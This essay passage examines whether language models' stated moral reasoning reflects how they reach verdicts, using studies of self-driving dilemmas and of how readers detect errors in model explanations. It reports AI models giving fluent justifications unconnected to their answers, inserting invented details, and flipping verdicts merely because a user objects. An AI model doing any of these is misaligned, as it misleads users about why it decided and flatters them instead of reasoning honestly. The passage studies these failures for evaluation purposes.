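If reasoning before a verdict were only a justification written early, we might expect it to resemble the justifications that models write afterwards. *Are Language Models Consequentialist or Deontological Moral Reasoners?* tested this with 640 dilemmas in which a self-driving car must hit one of two groups. Its method, MoralLens, uses 16 types of reason, such as saving the most lives or protecting the vulnerable, each classed as concerned with consequences or with duties. Another model matched the stated reasons to these types. The score is −1 if all the reasons concern duties and +1 if all concern consequences.

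| | Reasons after the decision | Reasons before the decision |
|---|---|---|
| Average score for reasons | 0.230 | 0.052 |
| Saved the larger group | 64.1% | 79.2% |

The reasons and the decisions both differed. The paper's abstract describes reasoning before the decision as favouring duties, but the average is slightly above zero, so "evenly balanced" is more accurate. More reasoning also doesn't always mean more talk of duties. In five of six comparisons, reasoning models appealed to consequences more than similar ordinary models told to reason first.

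Across models, reasons given before a decision were also better than reasons given afterwards at predicting how often the model saved the larger group. The researchers take this as a sign that earlier reasons are more faithful, though they say they can't establish causation. The comparison is between models, so it doesn't show that a particular reason changed a particular decision. Telling a model to reason first could also change both its decision and the style of its reasons. The models in Madur's study changed their stated ethical framework more often than their verdict, which could happen if much of the moral language preceded the verdict without shaping it.

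### Lists that leave the verdict unchanged

A list can be useful to the brother even if the model settled on its verdict before writing the list, because he can still reject a premise or notice that he has never applied it to himself.

He needs a list that supports the verdict. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (2026) distinguishes faithful reasoning, which reflects the information the model relied on, from valid reasoning. A list could be a poor record of how the model decided and still contain premises that lead logically to its verdict. The brother could then work out what would change if one of them were false. But if the verdict doesn't follow from the list, disputing a premise achieves little. *Reasoning or Rhetoric?* (2026) uses the term "moral ventriloquism" in discussing fluent moral explanations that may have no causal connection to the model's answer. A reader can't tell from the prose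 whether that connection exists, so a developer shouldn't present the list as an account of how the model decided unless tests support that.

The list must also help readers notice mistakes, and omissions are the hardest to notice. Park, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Critical or Compliant?*, showed each of 800 people a social situation, presented in a picture and text, along with a model's reasoning and verdict. Some of the reasoning was sound, and some contained an error the researchers introduced. Participants said whether they saw an error, then rated their agreement with the verdict and their trust in the system from 1 to 7.

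| Reasoning shown | Reported an error (%) | Agreement | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 15.5 | 4.21 | 3.23 |
| Important step left out | 39.4 | 4.00 | 2.86 |
| Contradiction | 69.0 | 3.52 | 2.33 |
| Invented detail | 66.3 | 3.38 | 2.22 |

About 60% of the participants missed an omission, even though the researchers had asked them directly whether there was an error. People who agreed with the verdict were less likely to report an error. The brother is therefore likely to catch an invented claim that his sister wanted the money, but may not notice that the list leaves out whether he could have taken his mother in. He knows more about his family than the participants knew about the pictures, which should help him check the facts but may not help him notice a value he takes for granted, especially if he agrees with the verdict.

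Tone also affects how carefully people read. Compared with a neutral style, a confident one lowered participants' odds of reporting an error by about 40%, while their trust hardly changed. A list meant for checking should therefore use neutral wording such as "this assumes that your mother objected" and avoid words such as "clearly".

To see what his objection changes, the brother could also tell the model that he rejects the principle about hands-on care and ask for the verdict again. If the model kept the verdict and produced a new principle to support it, the original list would have misled him about what the verdict depended on. A changed verdict would be harder to interpret, since Kim and Flanigan's results suggest that the model might have changed it just because he objected. To help tell whether the principle itself made the difference, he could ask again in a new conversation, with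 a different principle in the question and no sign of which one he favours.
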